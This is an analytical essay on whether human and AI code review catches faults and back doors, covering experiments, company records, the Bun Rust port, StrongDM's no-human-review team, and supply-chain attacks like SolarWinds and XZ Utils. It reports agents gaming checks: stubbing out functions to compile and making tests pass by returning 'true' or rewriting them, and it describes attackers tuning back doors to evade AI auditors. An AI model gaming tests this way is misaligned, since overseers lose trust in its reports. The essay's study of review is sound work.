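The participants who had missed the flaw then learned that the code, about 140 lines long, contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was. On a second look, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection and 7 of 52 found the missing check, but the other 60 still missed the flaw.

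A second experiment tested whether instructions help. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a code change with two flaws. The program revealed sensitive user data in an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Among the 33 people who received no special instructions, one (3%) found the first flaw and seven (21%) the second. Among the 117 who were asked to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 62% the second.

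Detection of the two flaws combined rose from 12% to 54%. The paper describes this as an eightfold increase, but that is a ratio of odds; the probability became about four and a half times as high. Giving some of the 117 participants a security checklist as well made no significant difference, even when the researchers had cut it to seven items that all applied to the change.

Participants' explanations suggest why the instruction worked but was not enough. Several people who did not receive it said they had been looking at structure or readability. Others did not know that MD5 was unsafe, and they could not have learned this from being asked to look harder. The effect may also be smaller in daily work, because every change in the experiment had a flaw, while a reviewer who checks for security all year will mostly find nothing.

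Other aids have had mixed results. According to *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), adding game-like features to a review tool made no difference to review quality in a test with 183 students. A tool that shows which other parts of a program a change affects helped participants find more bugs in less time, but only 11 people took part.

Audits of whole programs are no more reliable. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues had 30 developers audit a small web application for security flaws, and none found every known flaw. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites their view that manual review may be impractical because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability. It also notes that OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, considers review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early. Christopher Thompson and David Wagner concluded from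 more than 3,000 open-source projects that review reduces security bugs. These findings are compatible because review can remove many flaws over time without reliably catching any particular one.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect, because their chances of noticing a flaw are not independent. A team in which nobody knows about MD5 will approve it, whatever the team's size. If the chances were independent and each reviewer had a 21% chance of noticing the missing check, at least one of three reviewers would find it about half the time, and at least one of ten about 90% of the time. At 3%, the rate for the error message, it would take 23 reviewers to reach a 50% chance.

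### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Reviewers usually can't tell from the code itself whether a person or an AI wrote it, so some researchers have tested whether a label changes how they review it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students checked and repaired AI-generated code. Those who knew its origin did more checking and performed better on some measures. They also had a heavier mental workload, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which notes that the study used only short fragments of code.

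A much larger experiment found no such benefit. For *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision to some code. The revision was right or wrong, the code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. In an older test by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes labelled as a machine's work slightly less often.

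Reviewers say they are much more cautious than this. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 64.9% said they trusted AI-written pull requests less at the outset. 19.4% said they would block a human's change if doubts remained, and 43.9% said they would block an AI's.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar gap for changes that had already passed their automatic tests. When respondents rated their willingness to accept a reorganisation of existing code without further explanation, 146 rated the AI's version lower than the human's and 21 rated it higher. But the question about AI always came second and mentioned an additional human explanation, so the true effect of authorship may be smaller.

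Singh's result is the better evidence of how people act, because the participants made decisions about actual code. But it covers only single revisions, and reviewers may be more careful with a whole pull request from an unfamiliar agent. None of these experiments measured whether people miss more faults in AI-written code than in human-written code. The effect of complexity is still concerning, because an agent can easily produce a long and intricate change.

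AI-written code may also lack a check that normally happens before review. In about 15% of Cisco's reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewer, and reviewers then found hardly any defects. Smart Bear's analysts examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code, rather than that the notes had made reviewers less alert. Someone who submits an agent's code with an agent's summary has not had to explain the code.

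### Whether AI help weakens the reviewer

Reviewers learn to recognise faults partly by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, so they may lose that practice if AI does the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 52 developers, all of whom used Python at least once a week. The developers had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, which none of them had used.

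Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half could ask an AI assistant capable of writing complete solutions, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

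The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and explain errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The gap was smallest on questions about reading code, the skill closest to review. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and 52 people are too few to settle it.

They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

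| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

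People who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so the high scorers may have been more interested in learning the library.

Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen's work through a fellowship, presents the trial as evidence about people's ability to oversee AI. The company sells coding assistants, so the result goes against its commercial interest. The trial is weaker evidence about experienced reviewers, because it measured how people learn something new within about an hour, not whether they lose skills they already have.

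The trial also used GPT-4o, an old model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which require less thought from the user. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) places the trial among several in which AI improved people's immediate performance but left them no better, or worse, when they worked without it. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

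### What automatic auditors find

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, the machines exploited only 20 of 87 flawed programs, according to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017). The AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025, added language models and used real open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final using interviews, the teams' code and the competition's database.

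Seven systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of access to language models. They worked on 48 scored challenges drawn from 24 projects of between 16,000 and 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers had inserted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand to imitate past ones. Some challenges required a system to search a whole codebase, and others a single change.

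To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. It could also submit a patch, which had to stop the fault without breaking the program. Most teams combined fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for failures, with language models that read the code, picked out suspicious places and wrote inputs to trigger the suspected flaws.

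DARPA announced that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. At that price, a project could afford to audit every release, whereas a human audit of a large codebase takes years of work.

The systems' accuracy varied widely. For most, over 80% of the flaws they reported were real and over 75% of their patches were correct. For the system by the security company Theori, the figures were 61.8% and 31.7%. For FuzzingBrain, whose own code was more than 90% AI-written, they were 80.0% and 23.3%. Most of the errors came in bursts on a few challenges, but a maintainer who installed these two systems' patches without reading them would still have accepted more bad patches than good ones.

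The auditing systems were also unreliable as software. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in their scores to stability. Two of the leading systems probably broke down on the network tool Wireshark, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, silently failed on every challenge from one Java project while still signaling that it was running. An operator who sees no warnings from such a system can't assume that it has examined the code.

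The contest's accuracy figures measure the share of reports that were wrong, not how often an auditor flags harmless code. When malicious changes are rare, the rate of flagging harmless code largely determines how much work is left for people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project receives 300 changes a day, that one in 100,000 is malicious, and that an AI reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Maintainers would get three false alarms a day and a malicious change about once in 11 months, so they would have to dismiss about a thousand false alarms for each real attack and still take the real one seriously.

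The contest largely avoided this problem by requiring an input that anyone could run to confirm the fault. Reviewers can ask an AI tool for such an input, but only for faults that make a program fail visibly.

These systems used 2025 models, and newer AI tools have since found many faults in working software, including the Linux kernel, in code that many people had already read and tested. But the kernel's statistics count only accepted changes, so they don't measure what share of the existing faults the tools have found or how many false reports maintainers rejected.

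### Whether AI models share blind spots

Companies are beginning to use AI to review code written by AI. Practitioners quoted in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) worried that a second model would miss the first model's errors. Suppose a model leaves faults in 10 of every 1,000 changes. A reviewer that misses 20% of faults, regardless of type, lets two of the ten through. If the reviewer fails on exactly the same problems as the model that wrote the code, it lets all ten through.

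Research on errors supports part of this worry. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the results of a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much the same public text and code.

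In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Those tests used questions with fixed answers, and finding a fault in existing code is a different task from avoiding it while writing. A model that overlooks a case while writing code may notice it when asked to look for errors. A different model can also help, as one did with the weak assumptions behind Ebner's SafeJIT proof, although Ebner had specifically asked it to review those assumptions.

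Approval by a second model is some evidence that code is sound, but weaker evidence than the model's success rate on test flaws suggests if those flaws were human mistakes, because the two models may share blind spots. People share blind spots too, as the MD5 results show. Fuzzers and proof checkers are a useful addition because they do not depend on a model's judgement, and a crash reveals a fault whichever model wrote the code. But a model usually decides what to test or prove, and it can leave out the same case that the earlier models missed.

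### Flaws that someone hides on purpose

To make the test fair, researchers plant flaws that a competent reviewer could recognise. In the 2021 experiment, Braz and her colleagues made sure that the visible change contained everything needed to find the flaw. An attacker can instead spread a flaw over several harmless-looking changes, months apart, or put part of it in a file that reviewers rarely open. Reviewers would therefore probably catch an attacker's best-hidden flaws less often than they catch the flaws in experiments.

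Attackers can also test their work before submitting it. Suppose an AI auditor catches 90% of planted flaws and anyone can buy access to it. An attacker can write different versions of a back door, run the auditor on each and submit one that it misses. If each version has an independent 10% chance of being missed, an attacker who tries 22 versions has about a 90% chance of finding one that works. Versions of the same idea are not independent, so the attacker may need more attempts, but an agent can write them for little money. A defender can make this harder by using an auditor that outsiders can't access.

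The AI Cyber Challenge provides little evidence about back doors, because a flaw counted only if some input made the program misbehave in a way the test could detect. A login program that accepts a secret password runs as its author intended, without crashing. Even if a fuzzer guessed the password, the result would look like an ordinary successful login, and a reviewer would have to know who is supposed to have access to recognise the back door.

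Defenders can re-examine public code with each new generation of tools, an advantage that single-review experiments leave out. Auditors in 2026 may find a back door that reviewers missed in 2023. Repeated audits can expose a back door before it is used, but they come too late to stop a malicious update that steals passwords within minutes of installation.

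## What company records and surveys show when AI writes most of the code

The most detailed evidence on how often people at work still review code changes when AI has multiplied their number comes from one company's records. Experiments can't show this because they measure how many faults people find when they do review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The firm paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit their use. It gave the researchers records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis. Its codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines over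 that period.

### How much more code arrived

The firm labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. Their share rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while the average number of pull requests per active developer went from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The firm had also told everyone to merge more, so these figures don't show that AI caused the increase in pull requests per developer. Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't show it either, because the early adopters were far more productive before they had the tools.

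The researchers therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design. It compares each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then removes the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14 after adopting AI, while such colleagues go from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is 1.4 divided by 1.1, an increase of about 27%. The model has this form:

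log(pull requests by developer i in month t) = a_i + b × (1 if i uses AI in month t, otherwise 0) + c_t + error

Here a_i is the developer's usual level, c_t covers whatever affected everyone that month, and b is the effect of using AI. Because developers started at different times, the model can separate b from c_t. This assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have changed as their colleagues' did. The absence of an upward trend before adopters started supports this assumption, but they may have changed other working habits at the same time as they started using AI.

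By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average increase range from 14% to 42%, and the two most conservative are not statistically significant by the usual standard. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and reviewers had more and longer changes to check.

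### Who reviewed it

The firm's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive review (with a written human comment) | About 39% | About 21% |
| Silent human approval only | About 50% | About 50% |
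| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew more than these shares suggest, because the total also grew. If shares and volume changed over the same period, there were 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, or about nine times as many.

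Throughout, the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. The records can't show how well anyone read the code, because a silent reviewer may have read it carefully and a comment may be trivial. They do show that human review was more limited than the 89% suggests, even before AI wrote most of the code.

The firm coped by routing work around human review "rather than by reviewing faster", according to He and colleagues. Among merged changes that received a substantive review, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, and at least 114 at the peak. In 2026 the figure was still about 73. Waiting times for all changes recovered sooner because the firm sent fewer of them through substantive review and began to let AI review and automatic approval handle some.

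Reviewers did not neglect AI-written code more than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. This comparison within a month can't detect a decline in review that affects every pull request. The staggered design supports the claim that AI raised output, but the loss of human review is only a trend over time. It also reflects the managers' choice to keep merging at the new rate instead of waiting for reviewers.

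### Whether quality fell

The records contain no clear sign of more problems after merging, which would be expected if less human review let more faults through. The share of pull requests that the firm merged fell only from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence about quality because approval had become easier to get. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly.

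AI-written changes did not clearly lead to more bug fixes either. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so most of the gap is probably because the developer was busier.

He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that the measures cover only a short time and miss defects, incidents and damage to maintainability. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers didn't have the firm's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults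 or new ones that AI had introduced.

Any damage may also appear late. Most of the defects that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied only made code harder to understand or change, and the harm from leaving them in may come years later, when nobody can safely modify the program. Much of this firm's AI-written code was only a few months old when the records ended. A hidden back door would also not affect the revert rate until someone found it.

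The data are private and come from one firm with generous budgets and many new repositories. He and his colleagues consider their output figures an upper bound for the industry. It is unknown whether other firms have cut human review as sharply.

Public projects seem to have moved the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Maintainers of a public project can leave a stranger's change unmerged for months, whereas the firm's managers wanted their own staff's work released.

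Even this trend depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the GitHub data, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. For human-written pull requests, the author was the only person to check the change in 21.5% of cases. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The rule that a reviewer must be someone other than the author doesn't settle which is right when the author is a program.

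### What AI developers say about their own code

Companies that make AI models report some of the highest shares of AI-written code. Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In January, a spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, and about 90% of the code for Claude Code, its coding tool. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Satya Nadella put Microsoft's share at about 30% in April 2025.

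These figures come from the companies themselves, all of which sell AI coding tools. The figures have different dates and count different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. None measures the share of code that a person read before it ran.

Pichai said that engineers reviewed and accepted the AI's code. Accounts of Anthropic's practice vary. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, calls Claude the "primary creator and reviewer" of its code. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had told an interviewer that the product was fully writing, reviewing and security-scanning itself. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* instead describes Anthropic's engineers as directing and reviewing the work. These accounts could all be true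 if people review some changes and leave the rest to Claude, but the share that people review would matter a great deal.

Anthropic has published one test of its automated reviewer, which reads proposed code changes before they merge. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them. That is an improvement, because all of these bugs had passed the checks in use at the time. The other two thirds would still have reached users, and the estimate doesn't cover how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

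The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, HotHardware reports, but reviewers still have to read all the lines, including the unnecessary ones.

### Replacing the reader: Bun and StrongDM

Two projects went further and replaced most or all human reading with other checks. One translated an existing program, and the other writes new software.

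Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, joined Anthropic when the company bought Bun in December 2025. He had written it in Zig, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release Claude model to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

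Sumner began by spending about three hours with Claude on a translation guide. Agents then wrote a document on how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and Sumner read it and the guide himself. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code. Two more saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. A fourth agent applied their corrections.

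At the peak, the agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Keeping up with them would have taken 195 human reviewers, each reading 400 lines an hour. Sumner monitored the process instead, reading the agents' output for signs of trouble and having Claude change every agent's instructions when he found a problem. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

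The AI reviewers caught faults that the compiler had missed. In one case, the new code compiled without errors but released a block of memory that another library was still going to use, which would have corrupted memory when the code ran.

The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million separate checks. It is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as it had tested the Zig one. On 14 May the suite passed on all six supported platforms, and Sumner merged over a million new lines. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take one person more than 2,500 hours.

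Sumner writes that Claude Code has used the new version of Bun since a release on 17 June, and that "barely anyone noticed". To confirm the switch, Willison (2026), an independent programmer, had to search the compiled Claude Code program on his computer for a version number. He found Bun 1.4.0, although the newest full release on Bun's public page was 1.3.14. So Claude Code's users received the rewritten software before its general release.

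Few projects can rely on tests as heavily as Sumner did. The old program defined what the new one should do, and there was already a large test suite that the translating agents had not written. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a port like this needs a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well. The Bun port cost $165,000 at the model's list prices. The absence of complaints is good evidence that the new code works in ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it is secure or handles rare conditions correctly. Some of the Rust code is also marked "unsafe", which exempts it from part of the compiler's checking.

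StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, has applied a stricter rule to new code. A three-person team formed there in July 2025 on the principle that people must neither write nor review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the company's chief technology officer explains how the team checks the result.

Ordinary tests did not work at first because the agents learned to cheat. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returns "true" or by rewriting the test to fit the code. The team therefore writes scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of what a user wants to do, and often keeps them outside the codebase. A language model judges the software's behaviour in each attempt, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

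The team had agents build imitations of the services its software works with, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. As Willison (2026) understood it after visiting the team, the agents wrote the imitations from each service's public documentation (*How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*). The team aimed to make them work with the software libraries people use to connect to the real services. An imitation can still differ from the real service in ways that neither the documentation nor the libraries show, and the scenarios would then test the software against the wrong behaviour.

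Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an outside quality-assurance team, a traditional check that is expensive but effective. He finds it striking that a company would build security software this way, and he doubts the method is worthwhile if each engineer spends $1,000 a day on model use, as McCarthy recommends. McCarthy's post shows that a company is willing to work this way, but it gives no figures for defects or security incidents, so a customer couldn't judge the result from it.

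### What reviewers say they skip

Records show which changes people approved, but not why they ignored others. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports answers from 239 practitioners to a survey by researchers at the University of Saskatchewan. Of these, 77.8% said the number of pull requests needing review had grown since AI-written ones became common. They could choose several reasons for postponing or skipping an AI-written change:

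| Reason | Respondents |
|---|---|
| A vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| A very large change with no clear division into parts | 51.0% |
| No tests, although behaviour changes | 51.0% |
| Unfamiliar code with no explanation | 46.4% |
| Failing automatic tests that nobody has tried to fix | 39.7% |

Only 8.4% said they try to review everything regardless. Postponing a change until its author explains it is a sensible way to refuse bad work, but it becomes dangerous if someone else merges the change in the meantime, because large and unfamiliar changes most need review.

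One respondent has also stopped writing long educational comments when reviewing what looks like unedited AI output, and others said they had become blunter. But 125 of the 200 people who described a change in their habits said they now check code more actively, for instance by running it or inspecting its tests. One of them used to only glance over routine code and new tests, and now examines them with "maximum scrutiny".

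This is nearly the opposite of what the firm's records show. Both may be accurate, because the survey recruited mainly through public projects, where maintainers have more freedom to refuse. But people can't report the faults they overlooked, even if they can name the changes they chose to skip, and someone who approves a change after a quick look may sincerely call that a review. The sample was also self-selected. The researchers found 3,873 public email addresses, also advertised on LinkedIn, and received 261 responses. People with strong feelings about AI-written code may have been more likely to answer.

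Vendor surveys need more caution. ITPro's *Developers are slacking on AI-generated code safety* reports one by Cloudsmith, which sells tools for storing and tracking software packages and benefits if customers worry about them. In it, 93% of respondents said their organisation used AI-generated code. Some 31% spent ten hours or less a month validating, auditing or securing it, and one in twenty did not audit it at all. ITPro's headline goes beyond these numbers, because whether ten hours is enough depends partly on how much AI code a company has, and hours spent do not measure faults found. Cloudsmith's finding that only a quarter of engineering teams automatically generate and verify a bill of materials at every build is more useful, because it concerns a specific practice.

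Practitioners express a wider range of views in their public writing. Agarwal and colleagues collected blog posts and Reddit threads about code review and had a language model label a sample of 3,100. Some writers complain that AI has moved them from coding, which they enjoy, to reviewing, which they don't. Others want to hand review to AI altogether, and some fear that teams will gradually lose their understanding of their own software. The researchers used this material to build a theory that the effect of AI depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review. Many people who write about their work online are early adopters or vendors, so the collection is a better guide to the arguments than to how common each practice is.

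### Whether people need to understand what ships

Tests check only behaviour that somebody thought of, so they can miss a permission that nobody asked for, which a person who understands the code may notice. That understanding also matters when a system fails in a way the tests did not cover, because someone has to find the cause and repair it. If the agent that wrote the code is under suspicion, its explanation may be worth little.

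Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, an essay about StrongDM, makes this case while granting that agents may write better code than people do. Its main concern is that when such code fails, nobody will know why, because engineers will have stopped reading code years before. It also criticizes StrongDM's use of the same kind of model to write and judge its software, since the judge may miss the writer's mistakes. Finally, it raises the question of who would be liable for a fault in a module that no person had seen. Even a customer who knew exactly how StrongDM tests its software would have no accepted standard for deciding whether the testing is enough.

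People who prefer tests and outcomes can answer that human review never provided much understanding. Before AI wrote most of the code at the firm that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and in experiments reviewers often missed serious flaws in short changes. A test also runs again on every later version, even if the reviewer who understood the change has forgotten it or left the company. A rule that people must read all the code could also have hurt Bun's users. Sumner estimates that a port by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and says the team would never have done it, so the crashes would have continued.

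On this view, a company should judge software by how often it crashes, gives wrong answers or lets intruders in. If those rates hold steady while people read less of the code, the reading was not preventing many of these failures.

Judging updates by their outcomes works well for faults that are easy to see and reverse. If an update breaks a web page, users complain and the company restores the old version. A back door is harder to catch this way because the software seems to work normally until someone uses the back door, and by then reversing the update may be too late. The quality of the tests also matters. Bun's tests came from years of work on the original program, while a new project may have only tests that its own agents wrote. In that case, even if nobody reads every line, a person needs to understand at least what the tests check and what the software has permission to do.

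### Grading review by risk

When nobody can review everything, He and colleagues recommend that teams decide in advance which changes need human review. They also advise companies to set targets for the depth of review alongside their targets for output, and to track which code people no longer look at.

Reviewers already informally ask for more explanation of some changes than others. In the Saskatchewan survey, 73.6% were willing to accept an AI-written code cleanup without further explanation once it had passed its automatic tests, but only 5.4% would do the same for code that handles logins or security. Respondents also proposed asking for evidence suited to the change, such as a plan for undoing a database change. According to a study cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required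 human involvement.

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) turns the idea into formal rules for regulated industries such as banking. The rules assign each task to one of three levels based on whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether the company can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data is.

| Level | Example at a bank | What a person does |
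|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Changing the threshold for approving credit | Approves the plan before the agent writes code, then approves the release |
| Human over the loop | Changing the money-transfer screen in the bank's app | Approves the release after the agent has written and tested the code |
| Automated with monitoring | Adding a field to an internal log | Steps in if monitoring finds a problem |

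Kang estimates that this would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of AI coding, but the figure comes from a model, not a trial. The rules also contain an error. An internal tool gets the strictest level of oversight if it connects directly to a function such as credit approval. But any tool that serves customers directly is assigned to the middle level before that connection is checked. A customer-facing tool connected to credit approval would get less oversight than an internal one, even though Kang claims that higher risk never lowers the level.

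Kang would allow a task to move to a lower level after at least 20 releases in a row without trouble, provided compliance staff agree and reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes. But a process that causes trouble in one release out of 20 still has about a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row. Reviewers who approve everything without reading it would also keep the rejection rate low, which would help the task qualify for even less review. Kang recognises the danger of tired reviewers and proposes tracking how long they spend and how often they ask for changes.

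Any scheme of this kind depends on sorting changes correctly before anyone has read them closely. An agent may describe a change as a harmless reorganisation when it alters the program's behaviour. That may be why AI authorship lowered acceptance more for reorganisations than for any other kind of change in the Saskatchewan survey. Sorting by purpose is also risky, because a minor component often has the same access as an important one. For example, if changes to an internal log are approved automatically and the logging code runs inside the program that handles customers' passwords, a malicious change could steal them.

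## Case reports of malicious updates

In most of the malicious updates that have come to light, the attackers took over a step after code review, such as the server that builds the program or the account that publishes it, so the reviewers never saw the harmful code. Two older cases illustrate the main types. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders altered a trusted company's software after review. In the XZ Utils attack, the attacker spent years becoming one of the people who approve releases.

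### SolarWinds (2020)

SolarWinds is a US company whose Orion software monitors large computer networks, which gives it wide access to them. In 2019 intruders entered the company's network. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. In early 2020 the intruders installed a program on the server that built Orion. Each time the server compiled Orion, the program briefly replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original.

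SolarWinds' developers could read their source code and find nothing wrong, as in Thompson's compiler example. The company signed the finished file as usual, and from March 2020 customers' machines accepted it as a routine update.

SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The intruders used the back door against far fewer of them. In February 2021 the White House put the number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The back door lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation and disguised its messages as Orion's own traffic. A customer who tested the update on a spare machine for a few days would probably have seen nothing unusual.

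FireEye, a security company that used Orion, raised the alarm in December 2020, about nine months after the first bad update. Its staff had investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's login. They found that intruders had stolen FireEye's hacking tools, and traced the break-in to Orion. A second build on a separate server would have produced a different file and exposed the tampering much earlier. SolarWinds has since begun building its releases in parallel in separate environments and comparing the results.

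### XZ Utils (2024)

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. In 2022, several other accounts with hardly any history complained that Collin worked too slowly and pressed him to share the job. Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing releases.

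In February and March 2024, Tan published two versions with a back door. The back door would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through the SSH login service.

Anyone could read the project's repository, but most of the back door was inside compressed files that looked like test data. Tan put the short script that activated it only in the packaged release file, which Linux distributions commonly use to build their own copies. The file's signature was valid because signing releases was by then part of Tan's job. A rule requiring a second maintainer's approval would have depended entirely on Collin, an overworked volunteer who trusted Tan.

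Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the back door while measuring database speed on a test version of Debian. Logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ's library and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first bad release. The bad versions had reached development and testing branches of Debian, Fedora and other distributions, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

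The case can be used to argue both for and against the security of open-source software. Freund could trace a half-second delay to its cause because outsiders could inspect and run every part of the system. But he wasn't checking XZ for security, and a more efficient back door might have reached the next stable releases unnoticed. The distributions also test new versions for months before a stable release, which limited the harm at least as much as anyone's reading of the code.

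### LiteLLM in March 2026

In 2026, attackers repeatedly targeted software that AI developers use. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many AI providers through one interface. It may run on machines that hold the keys to those providers, cloud accounts and databases. People and automatic systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March, attackers published two versions that searched each machine for passwords and keys and sent them out.

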